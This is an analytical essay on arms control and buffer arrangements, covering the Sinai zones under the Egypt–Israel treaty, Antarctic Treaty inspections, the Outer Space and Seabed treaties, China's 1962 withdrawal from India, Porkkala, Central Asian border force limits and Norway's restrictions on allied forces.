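### Sinai before and after 1967

Israel invaded the Sinai Peninsula in October 1956, and Britain and France attacked Egypt soon afterwards. The UN then sent its first armed peacekeeping force, the UN Emergency Force, which stood between the Egyptian and Israeli armies while Israel withdrew. It later patrolled the border and could detain people trying to cross from Egypt into Israel.

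That border had been violent before 1956, with guerrilla raids into Israel and Israeli reprisals. It was largely quiet while the UN force was there. Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan, which had no such force, were much more violent. Fortna takes this as evidence that the force worked, though she adds that Jordan's larger population of Palestinian refugees explains part of the difference.

The force was stationed only on Egyptian soil and could stay only as long as Egypt agreed. President Nasser asked it to leave in May 1967, partly because other Arabs had accused him of hiding behind the UN. The Soviet Union had also told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Israel took the request as a sign that Egypt was about to attack, and attacked first on 5 June.

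Historians still don't know whether Nasser meant to attack unprovoked or only if Israel struck Syria. If he meant only to respond, the warning Israel received was a false alarm that helped to start the war. A country can use warning time to prepare its defences, but if it expects to win by striking first, it can use that time to attack instead.

The episode also illustrates a possible bias in Fortna's analysis, which tracks missions as they arrive and leave. If a government expels peacekeepers because it expects a war, that war can count as one that happened without peacekeepers, which makes them look more effective. Fortna points to a bias in the other direction too, since peacekeepers get no credit for a peace that continues after they go home.

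Egypt and Israel had no active peacekeeping force between them for the next six years. Clashes along the Suez Canal grew into another war in 1969, and in October 1973 Egypt crossed the canal in a surprise attack. An active force probably couldn't have prevented such a deliberate attack, but Fortna thinks it would have made surprise harder.

### From disengagement to a treaty

After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel separated their armies in stages. Under the January 1974 agreement, Israel pulled back from the Suez Canal and a new UN force took over a strip between the armies. Each side could keep up to 7,000 soldiers and 30 tanks in the area next to the strip. In September 1975, Israel agreed to withdraw farther east, beyond the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through the mountains of western Sinai. The limits rose to 8,000 soldiers and 75 tanks, and American civilians ran an early-warning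 system near the passes. The United States also promised Israel "remedial action" if Egypt broke the agreement, according to Charap and colleagues.

These arrangements gave the two governments time to negotiate. President Sadat of Egypt visited Jerusalem in 1977, and the Camp David talks followed in 1978. Fortna finds it hard to imagine either happening while the armies were still clashing in Sinai. If she is right, Sinai is a strong counterexample to the idea that buffer zones discourage rivals from settling their disputes.

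The March 1979 peace treaty returned all of Sinai to Egypt but divided it into three zones, with stricter limits closer to Israel. A fourth zone lies on the Israeli side.

| Zone | Location | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, next to the Suez Canal | One Egyptian division with up to 22,000 personnel and 230 tanks |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions with up to 4,000 personnel and light weapons |
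| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | No Egyptian army, only lightly armed civil police and international peacekeepers |
| D | A strip about 3 km wide inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions with up to 4,000 personnel and no tanks or artillery |

Egyptian tanks in zone A would have to drive well over 100 km to reach Israel by the northern route. At 20 km/h that would take more than five hours, compared with 12 minutes to cross the whole Korean zone. The burden falls mainly on Egypt, since Israel's zone D is far smaller than Egypt's three zones.

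The Soviet Union and several Arab states opposed a UN role in carrying out the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, so a separate body, the Multinational Force and Observers, took over in 1982. It still checks that neither side is preparing to attack. In 1967, Nasser sent the UN force home by withdrawing Egypt's consent. The treaty now requires both countries to agree before the peacekeepers leave, so Egypt would have to break it to expel them on its own.

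### How much did the zones do?

Egypt and Israel have changed the limits several times by agreement. In 2005, when Israel left Gaza, it let Egypt station 750 border guards along the Gaza border in zone C. After 2011, when militants in northern Sinai became a serious threat, Israel also accepted Egyptian troops, tanks and aircraft where the treaty did not allow them.

This flexibility probably helped the treaty survive, but it made violations harder to recognise. An Egyptian tank in zone C was a violation in 1985, but an observer who sees one there today also has to know whether Israel agreed to it, how many tanks it agreed to and for how long. In 2025 Israeli officials complained that Egypt had gone beyond what they had accepted, and pointed to longer runways and underground storage sites that might have offensive uses. Egypt did not dispute that the facilities existed, but said that its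 forces were guarding the border against militants and smugglers and that it had coordinated their deployment in advance.

The peace has survived the easing of the limits, which suggests that the zones were not the main obstacle to war. If they had been, moving tanks and troops back into eastern Sinai should have been dangerous. The peace has also survived the assassination of Sadat in 1981, the fall of President Mubarak in 2011 and the war in Gaza that began in 2023.

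Egypt also has far more to lose than it did in 1967. The peacekeeping force of 1956 came without a peace settlement, and Nasser lost little at first by expelling it. Under the treaty Egypt recovered Sinai, and it has since received American military aid, usually $1.3 billion a year. Israel no longer has to prepare for a war with its strongest neighbour. Either government would risk these gains by attacking, whether or not anyone was patrolling zone C.

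However, the two sides might never have reached a settlement without the zones. Egypt insisted on getting back all of Sinai, and Israel did not want the Egyptian army on its border. Returning the land while keeping most of the Egyptian army in the west satisfied both demands. The zones therefore probably did more to make the treaty possible than they have done since to prevent an attack, which neither government has much reason to launch.

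## How does the Antarctic Treaty show that a continent is unarmed?

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, before any of them had put missiles or combat troops in Antarctica. In Sinai, by contrast, the zones followed a series of wars, and armies had to withdraw before anyone could check that they had gone. The treaty took effect in June 1961 and covers all land, ice and water south of 60° south.

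### The bargain of 1959

Article I reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only" and bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Armed forces may still go there to support research, because they own many of the ships and aircraft that can reach it. A soldier's presence in Antarctica is therefore not in itself a violation, as it would be in the empty strip on the Golan, and observers would have to know what he was doing to judge whether he was breaking the treaty.

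Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The treaty allows nuclear power, and the US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo, the main American station, from 1962 to 1972.

Article IV leaves open the question of who owns the continent. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. The United States and Russia claim nothing but reserve the right to do so. While the treaty is in force, countries may keep their existing claims but may not enlarge them or make new ones. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, former State Department official William Muntean explains that the claimants could no longer govern the land they claimed, so they insisted on the arms rules in Articles I and V to keep others from using it to threaten them.

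Article VII provides two ways to check that Antarctica is unarmed. Each member must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. The 29 "consultative parties", which do substantial research in Antarctica and make decisions by consensus, may also send observers, who have complete freedom of access to every station and installation at any time. The other 29 members have no right to inspect. Observers may inspect ships and aircraft only where they load or unload, so they may not board a warship passing through the Southern Ocean, and its passage breaks no rule.

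### Why the superpowers agreed

The United States wanted to gain experience with inspections, which Herman Phleger, its chief negotiator, told the Senate it could use in later agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) points out that the Soviet Union was resisting on-site inspection of its own facilities throughout this period.

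Soviet motives are less well documented, but the treaty had clear attractions for Moscow. It secured the Soviet stations on a continent mostly claimed by American allies, and it let Soviet observers into American stations. It also exposed few Soviet secrets, because inspectors at a weather station 15,000 km from Moscow learn nothing about where the bombers are. In Coe and Vaynman's account, that kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

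The Americans insisted that each country be allowed to inspect alone, because they had found joint inspections difficult during the Korean War. New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, visiting two stations run by its ally, the United States. An American team inspected several stations in 1964, including two Soviet ones, and the United States published the results. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told the team to bear in mind that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative.

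Press and McGee think this precedent helped lead to inspections under later treaties, including the INF Treaty. If so, its influence was slow, since the Soviet Union did not accept regular inspections of its missile sites until 1987, 28 years after it accepted inspections in Antarctica. By then it had a new leader and many other reasons to agree.

### An inspection from start to finish

In December 2019 the United States sent the other members the names of its inspectors, as the rules require, but did not tell them where the team was going. The team, led by Muntean, included security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard and experts on polar science and the environment. They prepared by studying what each country had already disclosed about its sites.

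The American team notified three stations about 36 hours before it reached the first. The stations were South Korea's Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli and one, later named Qinling, that China was building on Inexpressible Island. Such notice is a courtesy that also reduces the risk of an accident. The Americans did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area, that they were coming. This underlined that a claimant cannot block an inspection.

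The inspectors had access to every part of all three stations. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, although military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations. They also inspected a protected nature area and a runway under construction. In their published report, the inspectors recorded no violation of the rules on peaceful use and urged China to complete an environmental evaluation of its new station, which China did in October 2021.

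Four Australian inspectors visited two of the same stations that season, and four others belonging to Germany, China, Russia and Belarus. They too had full access and found no breach of the arms rules, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. But they reported that Jang Bogo used no military personnel, while the Americans found some there. People may have arrived or left between the two visits, or the teams may have counted differently. Either way, nobody had broken Article I, which allows soldiers to support research. The difference shows how hard it is to establish even a simple fact about people from a visit of a few hours.

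The Australians also depended heavily on other countries. They flew in on an American aircraft and toured the first three stations by Italian helicopter. Russia housed them at Molodezhnaya, one of the stations they had come to inspect, and they stayed more than a week, partly because of bad weather. Inspectors can't easily surprise their hosts when they rely on them for transport and lodging.

### How much have inspectors seen?

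The treaty's secretariat counted 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, or about one a year. A single inspection can cover many sites, and the United Kingdom visited 138 in eight inspections. The United States has carried out the most inspections, although Muntean gives conflicting totals for it, 17 by 2020 in one article and 16 by 2026 in another.

At least three more inspections have followed. Polar Journal reports that Australia and France inspected each other's stations on the coast of East Antarctica in the summer of 2023–24. In January 2026, American inspectors arrived unannounced at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) describes this as the first American inspection since 2020.

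The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists 40 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998, including 34 with no recorded inspection at any time. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because most of the 34 were huts, airstrips and summer camps. Only one was open all year, Russia's Progress station in the Larsemann Hills, where the Americans inspected the Russian station in 2026.

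The lack of inspections at China's Kunlun station is harder to dismiss. China opened the station in 2009 near the highest point of the ice sheet, on land that Australia claims. It operates only in summer, but after ten summers no inspector had visited, according to ABC News.

Large stations can also go decades between inspections. Nobody inspected Molodezhnaya on the ground between 1983 and 2020, when the Australians landed there, although an Australian aircraft observed it from above in 2010. France's Dumont d'Urville had no inspection between 1995 and 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Division. If inspectors visited a station at random, with a 5% chance of a visit in any year, and never missed a violation, a violation would still have a 77% chance of going undetected for five years (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

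That would be far too slow for a strip between two armies. It matters less in Antarctica, because building a missile base there would take years of shipments through a few summer harbours and runways, in view of satellites and often of neighbouring stations. Inspections therefore supplement other evidence about large installations. They may be the only check for a crate of rifles or a few undeclared officers, but a weak one, since 36 hours is long enough to hide either.

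No inspection is known to have found a breach of the arms rules. Inspectors have found many more environmental problems to criticise, especially since the members added an environmental protocol, signed in 1991 and in effect from 1998. At Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, Australian inspectors saw decaying buildings, waste and stores of possibly hazardous materials, and said cleaning up should be a priority.

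Australia has a similar problem at Wilkes, a station it abandoned in the 1960s. Daily Maverick's *La romance fraustralienne* (2024) reports that hazardous waste covering an area the size of 45 football fields had lain there for decades while Australia counted as fully compliant with the environmental rules. In *Australia's Antarctic Territory* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), a parliamentary committee recommended a clean-up.

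### Where the system is weak

Inspections are expensive, mostly because of the travel, and a country without its own polar ships and aircraft can hardly carry one out alone. Countries can share the cost, as the United Kingdom did in seven of its eight inspections, or observe from the air, which the treaty allows. The Australian committee wanted more inspections and also suggested using satellite images and drones. Press and McGee also favour new airborne technology, partly because it would let countries with little transport take part. Aerial images would help more with spotting new buildings and runways than with checking what is inside a building.

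A few countries do most of the inspecting. The number of countries that inspect has grown from 12 in the treaty's first three decades to 22 in the next three, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are still the most active. China has carried out two inspections since it gained the right in 1985. Russia took part in two in 2012, both with the United States. Countries with territorial claims tend to inspect within them. Argentina and Chile have each carried out six inspections, all in their own claims. In May 2026 Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked to become consultative parties, which would have given them the right to inspect, but the members could not agree on their requests.

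Arms can still be checked when a few countries do most of the inspecting, as long as rivals inspect each other. The United States, the most active inspector, also has the most reason to look for Chinese and Russian violations. If it reported a violation, confirmation from a small neutral country would make the report more credible.

Inspectors can recommend changes, but nobody has to make them. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, describes how nine countries tried to draw lessons from ten years of reports. Their proposals included fire alarms, shared internet bandwidth and better treatment of waste water. Some members objected that having to report on their response would infringe their sovereignty, and almost nothing passed except a better archive.

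China's environmental evaluation is evidence that governments sometimes act on published criticism. However, problems with sewage and fire alarms are very different from missiles. Norway suggested in the 2017 discussions that breaches of the treaty might need formal follow-up even if advice did not. No such procedure exists for arms, and according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation. If inspectors found a missile, the members would have to negotiate, go to arbitration, or all agree to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

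Advance notice works less well than inspection. By 2023, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none from 2017 to 2022, although it later resumed. Muntean writes that hardly any member provides the compulsory information on military personnel and equipment. However, Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, writes that most members generally comply, and lists recent declarations by Brazil, India, Japan and Peru.

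The members began to respond at their meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, where they adopted a resolution urging governments to make more use of the shared reporting system, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). They also welcomed the report on the American inspection. The meetings are closed to the press, but the minutes came out in less than a month, which may be a record, according to Walters's *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026). The resolution is only a recommendation, and the number of reports the members file will show whether it works.

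### Antennas

The most serious criticism is that some equipment is dual-use, meaning it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Four Chinese stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS, according to a report cited by The Soufan Center (2026). A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known position whose measurements make the whole network more accurate. Scientists, ship captains and missile forces can all use the improved signal. The planned satellite ground station at Qinling might also pick up data from rockets launched in Australia and New Zealand.

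Some of the allegations concern undeclared military personnel. Szpak relays reports that a Chinese army logistics expert supported work on BeiDou in Antarctica in 2013–14, and that army specialists had earlier helped build a radar at Zhongshan station, neither of which China declared. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told China Decoded that the American government believed China was militarising some bases and had undeclared personnel there, but he offered no evidence. The charge of failing to declare personnel is easier to judge than the charge of militarising bases, since the treaty clearly requires notice of military personnel whatever they are doing.

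Other countries also have such equipment. Szpak mentions Russian and Indian facilities, and Muntean includes American GPS and European Galileo installations among the systems that deserve a closer look. He proposes studying what countries have already disclosed and, if necessary, adding questions about dual-use equipment to the reporting system. Press and McGee note the criticism but decline to debate it. They argue that better reporting and inspection would reassure members anyway.

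Inspectors can check the ban on weapons and military bases on the spot, but they can't tell whether an antenna serves "peaceful purposes". An inspector at Zhongshan can count the dishes and see where they point, but not whether a missile unit in China, thousands of kilometres outside the treaty area, uses the data. More inspections would give a better inventory of antennas without solving this problem. Banning the antennas altogether would be easy to check, but scientists would lose communications and navigation they depend on.

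### Outer space and the seabed

Governments also banned some weapons from two other places before anyone had put them there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reused much of the Antarctic Treaty's wording for the Moon and other celestial bodies, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 applied a narrower ban to the ocean floor.

| Treaty | What it forbids | What others may inspect | Use of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
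| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of 60° south | All stations at any time, and ships and aircraft where they load or unload | More than 60 inspections |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space, and bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on celestial bodies | Stations and vehicles on celestial bodies, after reasonable notice | None |
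| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast | Anything there by observation that does not interfere, with closer inspection by arrangement | Navies can watch freely, but there is no known formal request for an inspection |

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases and tests of any weapon on celestial bodies, but in orbit it forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit are therefore legal, and so are ballistic missiles that only pass through space. In 1967 the United States accepted that a new Soviet missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing one circuit did not break the treaty.

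Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and vehicles on celestial bodies to visitors from other member states, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable advance notice. Nobody has used it, because no country has a station on the Moon and visiting another country's lander would be too expensive for the little anyone would learn. The article does not apply to orbit, so it gives countries no right to inspect satellites for nuclear weapons and would give them none to inspect computers there. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Under the treaty, no other country could demand to look inside such a satellite, before or after launch.

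The Seabed Treaty lets any member observe what others do on the ocean floor beyond the 12-mile zone. If doubts remain, the two sides must consult and cooperate on further checks, which may include inspecting the object in question. A member can take an unresolved case to the Security Council. The treaty doesn't cover submarines, which carry nuclear missiles through the water above, and it doesn't forbid the networks of underwater microphones that navies use to track them.

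In both cases the great powers banned things they did not have and kept the things they were already using. A ban is much easier to agree on before anyone has what it prohibits. Nobody has to destroy anything or prove that everything has been destroyed, no branch of the armed forces loses a base, and governments may not yet know which of them would benefit most from an arms race.

### Did anyone want to arm Antarctica?

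If nobody wanted weapons in Antarctica, their absence is no evidence that the treaty works. Several facts support this objection. The shortest missile routes between the United States and the Soviet Union crossed the Arctic, and submarines could hide missiles closer to their targets than any Antarctic base could. Supplying an Antarctic garrison would have been extremely expensive. The treaty has not clearly prevented the one military use that has become valuable there, which is satellite navigation and communication.

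But governments at the time considered the danger real. According to the *Antarctic Science* editorial, negotiators wanted above all to stop either superpower from installing ballistic missiles in Antarctica. Countries in the southern hemisphere worried about nuclear tests and waste. The territorial dispute had already led to shooting in 1952, when Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party.

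A state may also build a base it doesn't want because it fears that its rival will build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 3 by building a base and 5 by being the only one without a base. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, staying out has an expected loss of 5*p*, so a state should build when *p* is above 60%. Both states stay out as long as each is fairly sure the other will, but if they become suspicious enough, both build. Inspections can prevent this by keeping *p* low, even if they never find anything. Press and McGee call this benefit mutual assurance. This explanation fits the 1950s reasonably well, but nobody can say how close *p* came to 60%.

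The Falklands War of 1982 provides weak evidence that the treaty restrained Argentina and the United Kingdom. The two countries, whose Antarctic claims overlap, fought over islands in the South Atlantic. The last Argentine party surrendered on South Thule, about 60 km north of the treaty area, which begins at 60° south. Both countries also had stations just inside the area, in the South Orkney Islands, and neither attacked the other's. The evidence is weak because the stations had little military value, though this was partly because the treaty had kept garrisons out.

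The record is better evidence that rivals will accept inspections than that inspections restrain them. Rivals have let each other's officials into their Antarctic stations for more than 60 years, including during the Cold War and in January 2026, when relations between the United States and both Russia and China were poor. The visits have not caused the disputes that inspections caused in Iraq. But the hosts had few secrets there, so the visits don't show that the same governments would admit inspectors to places where they had many. The visits also don't show that inspectors could stop a country that badly wanted a military base in Antarctica, since no country is known to have tried to build one.

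Mining could make the land itself more valuable. The environmental protocol bans it with no expiry date, but from 2048 any consultative party can call for a review conference. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, suggests that China may turn its attention to Antarctic minerals after that date. A country with a mine in Antarctica would have a stronger reason to put guards there than any country had in 1959.

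## Has a stronger party ever kept out of a place in order to be believed?

No country had to abandon a base to join the Antarctic Treaty. It is harder to find a country that left a place it held when no rival could have forced it out. The clearest case is China, which withdrew after beating India in their 1962 war. The Soviet Union handed back a naval base in Finland in 1956, and in 1997 China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to limit their forces near their common borders. Reassurance is a plausible motive in all three cases, but not the only one.

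### China's first pullback

China and India dispute two stretches of the Himalayas. In the east, India treats the McMahon Line, which dates from a 1914 conference, as the border, while China claims land south of it. In the west, China holds Aksai Chin, a high desert that India also claims. An important Chinese road to Tibet runs through it.

China tried pulling back in 1959, three years before its war with India. After a clash that August, Mao Zedong told his colleagues that conflict was inevitable while soldiers stood "nose to nose". He proposed that both sides withdraw 20 km, and that China do so alone if India refused. In November Premier Zhou Enlai suggested a demilitarized zone and a meeting of prime ministers, but India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, would not meet him until China left land that India claimed. According to Mastro's *The Great Divide*, China stopped patrolling within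 20 km of the line anyway.

The frontier was calmer for about two years. Then, in November 1961, India began its Forward Policy of setting up small army posts deep in disputed land. India's official history of the war defends this by claiming that Chinese posts had been gradually moving into the empty corridor, so India had to occupy what remained. At first Chinese soldiers fell back when they met a new Indian post, which encouraged India to build more. Indian leaders wrongly concluded from China's restraint that it would not fight. China resumed its patrols, and in October 1962 it attacked.

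### The withdrawal of 1962

By 21 November the Indian army was in full retreat and Chinese troops were close to Tezpur, a town in the plains of Assam. China then declared a ceasefire and promised that, starting on 1 December, its troops would withdraw to 20 km behind the "line of actual control" of 7 November 1959. This was the line that China said had divided the territory held by each side on that date. People still disagree about why China withdrew, as Shukla noted in *Why did the victorious Chinese army withdraw in 1962?* (2022).

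In the east, China gave up all the territory it had captured, including the strategic town of Tawang. All its troops were north of the McMahon Line by 1 March 1963, according to *What did China Gain at the End of the Fighting in November 1962?* (2012), from the Indian defence think tank IDSA. By its own count, China also returned two aircraft, about 200 guns and some 2 million bullets.

China gave up much less in the west. It kept Aksai Chin, and the line it chose left it with more land than it would have had if both armies had returned to their positions of 8 September 1962, as India wanted. Mastro puts the difference at 2,500 square miles (about 6,500 km²) and IDSA at only 2,000 km². In 1960 Zhou had hinted at a similar division, with India keeping the east and China the west, so the land China left in 1962 was mostly land it had already been willing to trade.

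India could check the withdrawal because its soldiers followed the retreating Chinese and its aircraft flew overhead, nine of them on 10 December alone. These details come from a Chinese foreign ministry report, *A Comparison of China's and India's Actions since 21 November 1962* (1962), which lists them as provocations. Some of the flights went as far as Lhasa, but others must have helped India confirm that China was keeping its word.

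On 25 February 1963 Nehru told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, that the Chinese had probably vacated all of the 20 km corridor (Lok Sabha 1963). He found it hard to be exact, and said that some patrols had come into the southern parts. Nehru had just lost a war to China and had no reason to flatter it, so his statement is good evidence that the withdrawal was real.

It did not make him trust China. In a letter of 1 December, reported in *Attempt to Retain Indian Territory* (1962), he had objected that China could not decide alone where the line ran. The two governments also disagreed about the emptied strip in the west, where China wanted to keep its own posts and have India abandon any it had set up since 1959. Six non-aligned countries suggested a demilitarized zone with civilian posts from both sides, according to the archive record *Proposals of the Conference of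 Six Non-Aligned Nations Held at Colombo*, but China would not accept that part of their plan.

China meant the withdrawal as a signal. Its vice foreign minister, Zhang Hanfu, told ambassadors from other socialist countries that it was enough to show China's "great sincerity", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Hanfu and Ambassadors* (1962). The Vietnamese ambassador welcomed the news but said some people thought China was withdrawing because it had lost. Zhang pointed out that Nehru himself was telling parliament about India's defeats.

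The offer also came with a threat, as China reserved the right to strike back if Indian forces did not stay 20 km away on their own side. Lakshmi Menon, an Indian minister, said in December that India would not accept this demand in the east. Mastro writes that India nevertheless kept its distance there, ignored the demand elsewhere, and met no further pressure from China.

### Reassurance or winter?

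IDSA explains the withdrawal on military grounds, without appealing to sincerity. Snow was about to close the passes behind the Chinese army, whose supply lines were already too long. India could have brought tanks and heavy artillery to the plains much more easily than to the mountains, and American and British arms were arriving. In December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the same point about Western arms and asked whether China would not have done better to stay where it had started.

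These are good reasons for leaving the edge of Assam, but weaker ones for giving up Tawang. IDSA itself argues that India would have struggled to retake the town if China had stopped there in October. Winter also didn't require China to withdraw 20 km behind its own line.

The timing also suggests that Western arms did not force China to withdraw. Chinese staff officers planned the halt, ceasefire and withdrawal in October, before the attack began, and the American shipment that Mastro describes landed on 3 November. But the planners gave "practical difficulties" at home as their reason. So although the early plan shows that China did not leave in a panic, it may still have left because staying would have been expensive.

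Mao had told his generals that if the army fought well, it would guarantee at least thirty years of peace with India. He expected India to keep the peace because it remembered its defeat, whether or not it believed China was friendly. An army that has just shown it can advance at will also loses less by going home. Most likely, China withdrew because it had taught India the lesson it wanted to teach, held the land it most valued, and saw some diplomatic benefit in leaving the rest.

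India became more cautious and dropped the Forward Policy. It could believe that Chinese troops had gone, but it still prepared for their return by modernising its army, moving closer to the Soviet Union and keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons.

### The line since 1962

*Key Developments in the Sino–Indian CBM Process* (Devabhaktuni, Rudolph and Sevak, 1998) says the withdrawal left a demilitarized zone in the west and a line without one in the east. Tension rose again in 1986–87. In 1993 the two governments promised to respect the line of actual control. In 1996, though they had still not agreed where the line ran, they barred combat aircraft from flying within 10 km of it and soldiers from opening fire within 2 km.

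Tuoi Tre News (2013) reported India's account that in April 2013 up to 50 Chinese soldiers went 19 km past what India considered the line. In 1962 China had promised to stay about that far back on its own side. After three weeks, the two governments agreed to restore the earlier position, but they did not publish the terms.

On 15 June 2020 soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. These were the first reported deaths on the frontier since 1975, according to The National. China's 20 km gap had plainly disappeared by the time of this fight, though it is hard to say when.

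The two armies created a buffer area at Galwan later that year, and in February 2021 they agreed to stop patrolling a 9 km stretch on the north bank of Pangong Tso, a lake about 150 km away. India also gave up high ground its troops had occupied in a secret operation the previous August. These areas bind both sides, whereas the 1962 pullback was based on an announcement by China. The two sides also don't have to agree on where the line runs to recognize a violation, because any patrol in the closed stretch breaks the agreement. But each country has to keep its soldiers off land it considers its own.

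### Porkkala

In 1944 the Soviet Union made Finland lease it the Porkkala peninsula, close to Helsinki, as a base for 50 years. The base stood at the narrowest point of the Gulf of Finland, the sea route to Leningrad. The Soviet Union gave the peninsula back in early 1956, with 38 years left on the lease, although Finland could not have forced it to.

The Finns saw this as a large concession. Jalonen (2001), in *What if?*, describes a heavily armed base, sealed off from its surroundings, that left Finns wondering whether the whole country might suffer the same fate. Because Finns took over the land, they could easily check that the Soviet forces had gone. According to Cold War Sites, most of the former inhabitants returned to their old homes and had to rebuild an area that had fallen into ruin.

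Moscow lost much less. New weapons had made the base less important by 1955, and the Soviet navy had a strong new centre at Kaliningrad. The handover also suited Soviet diplomacy. The thesis *Khrushchev's Beau Geste* (2016) finds no commonly accepted explanation for the return, but connects it to the new foreign policy after Stalin's death and to the courting of non-aligned countries. The two motives fit together well, since Moscow could make a diplomatic gesture by giving up a base it no longer needed much.

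Soviet forces never came back to Porkkala, but in November 1956 the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary. Leaving Porkkala was poor evidence of what Moscow would do in a country it cared more about controlling.

### A hundred kilometres on either side

In 1997, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit the forces they keep within 100 km of China's border with the other four, which is more than 7,600 km long. China may have up to 130,400 personnel there, according to Our China Story (2025), and 3,900 tanks. The other four together may have the same numbers, and Russia's share of the tanks is 3,810. The agreement leaves no strip empty, and FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas* explains that there would be no "vacuum" because troops would stay where they were.

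The personnel ceiling allows an average of about 17 people per kilometre of border, but an attacker would mass its troops in one place. A 1996 agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996), deals with part of this problem. It caps exercises near the eastern part of the Russian–Chinese border at 40,000 participants and requires ten days' notice before 9,000 or more troops temporarily enter the 100 km zone. It also bars both sides from deploying new units other than border troops within 10 km of the border.

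A limit on troop numbers is harder to check than a complete ban, so the parties inspect each other. They had carried out more than 140 inspections by 2017, according to China Daily's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese team visited Russian bases on 2–3 June 2026. The Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said in 2025 that all five countries were complying and had fewer troops in the zone than the limits allow (Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025)). Outsiders cannot confirm this because the exchanged data is secret under the agreement.

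Russia gave up little by accepting the limits. It was to cut its forces in the zone by 15%, but the cut was part of a reform of its whole army. The limits did not cover strategic missiles, long-range aviation or the navy (Business Standard, 1997). Russia has even less reason to break them today, since it needs its troops for the war in Ukraine.

The inspections are more informative than the troop cuts. By Fortna's reasoning about peacekeepers, a government preparing to invade its neighbour would not want that neighbour's officers visiting its bases every year. The agreement was to run until the end of 2020 but is still in force, so both sides evidently think the visits are worthwhile.

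### Norway's limits on its allies

Norway is much weaker than Russia, and it has mainly restricted its allies' forces rather than its own. When it helped found NATO in 1949, it barred allied military aircraft from flying above latitude 68°N. About a decade later it moved the limit to longitude 24°E, which kept only the part of the far north nearest Russia closed to them, according to The Barents Observer (2023). For decades it also refused to host NATO exercises in Finnmark, the county on the Russian border (News in English's *Norway ends ban on NATO exercises in Finnmark*). Norway wanted to avoid provoking Russia, which bases its main naval nuclear forces on the neighbouring Kola Peninsula.

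The real danger, from the Soviet point of view, was that Norway could offer a much stronger country a base close to those nuclear forces. The Norwegian army alone could hardly have worried Moscow, so keeping the United States and Britain at a distance removed that danger. It also weakened Norway's preparations for war, because allied soldiers could not train on ground they might have to defend. NATO lost less, since its surveillance aircraft could still reach the Barents Sea from Scotland or Iceland through international airspace.

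Norway has loosened these limits step by step. In May 2025, the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Norway is adjusting its guidelines in Finnmark to enable more training* announced more room for allied flights, port calls and land exercises, and said Norway would decide case by case on activity in the more eastern parts of Finnmark. On 18 August 2026, two British aircraft took off from Norwegian bases on missions over waters north of the Kola Peninsula. One was an electronic intelligence aircraft, and Radio Canada International's *Norway softens self-imposed restrictions on allied surveillance aircraft monitoring Russia’s nuclear fleet* calls its departure from Norway highly unusual. Norway apparently still keeps such flights out of the airspace over eastern Finnmark.

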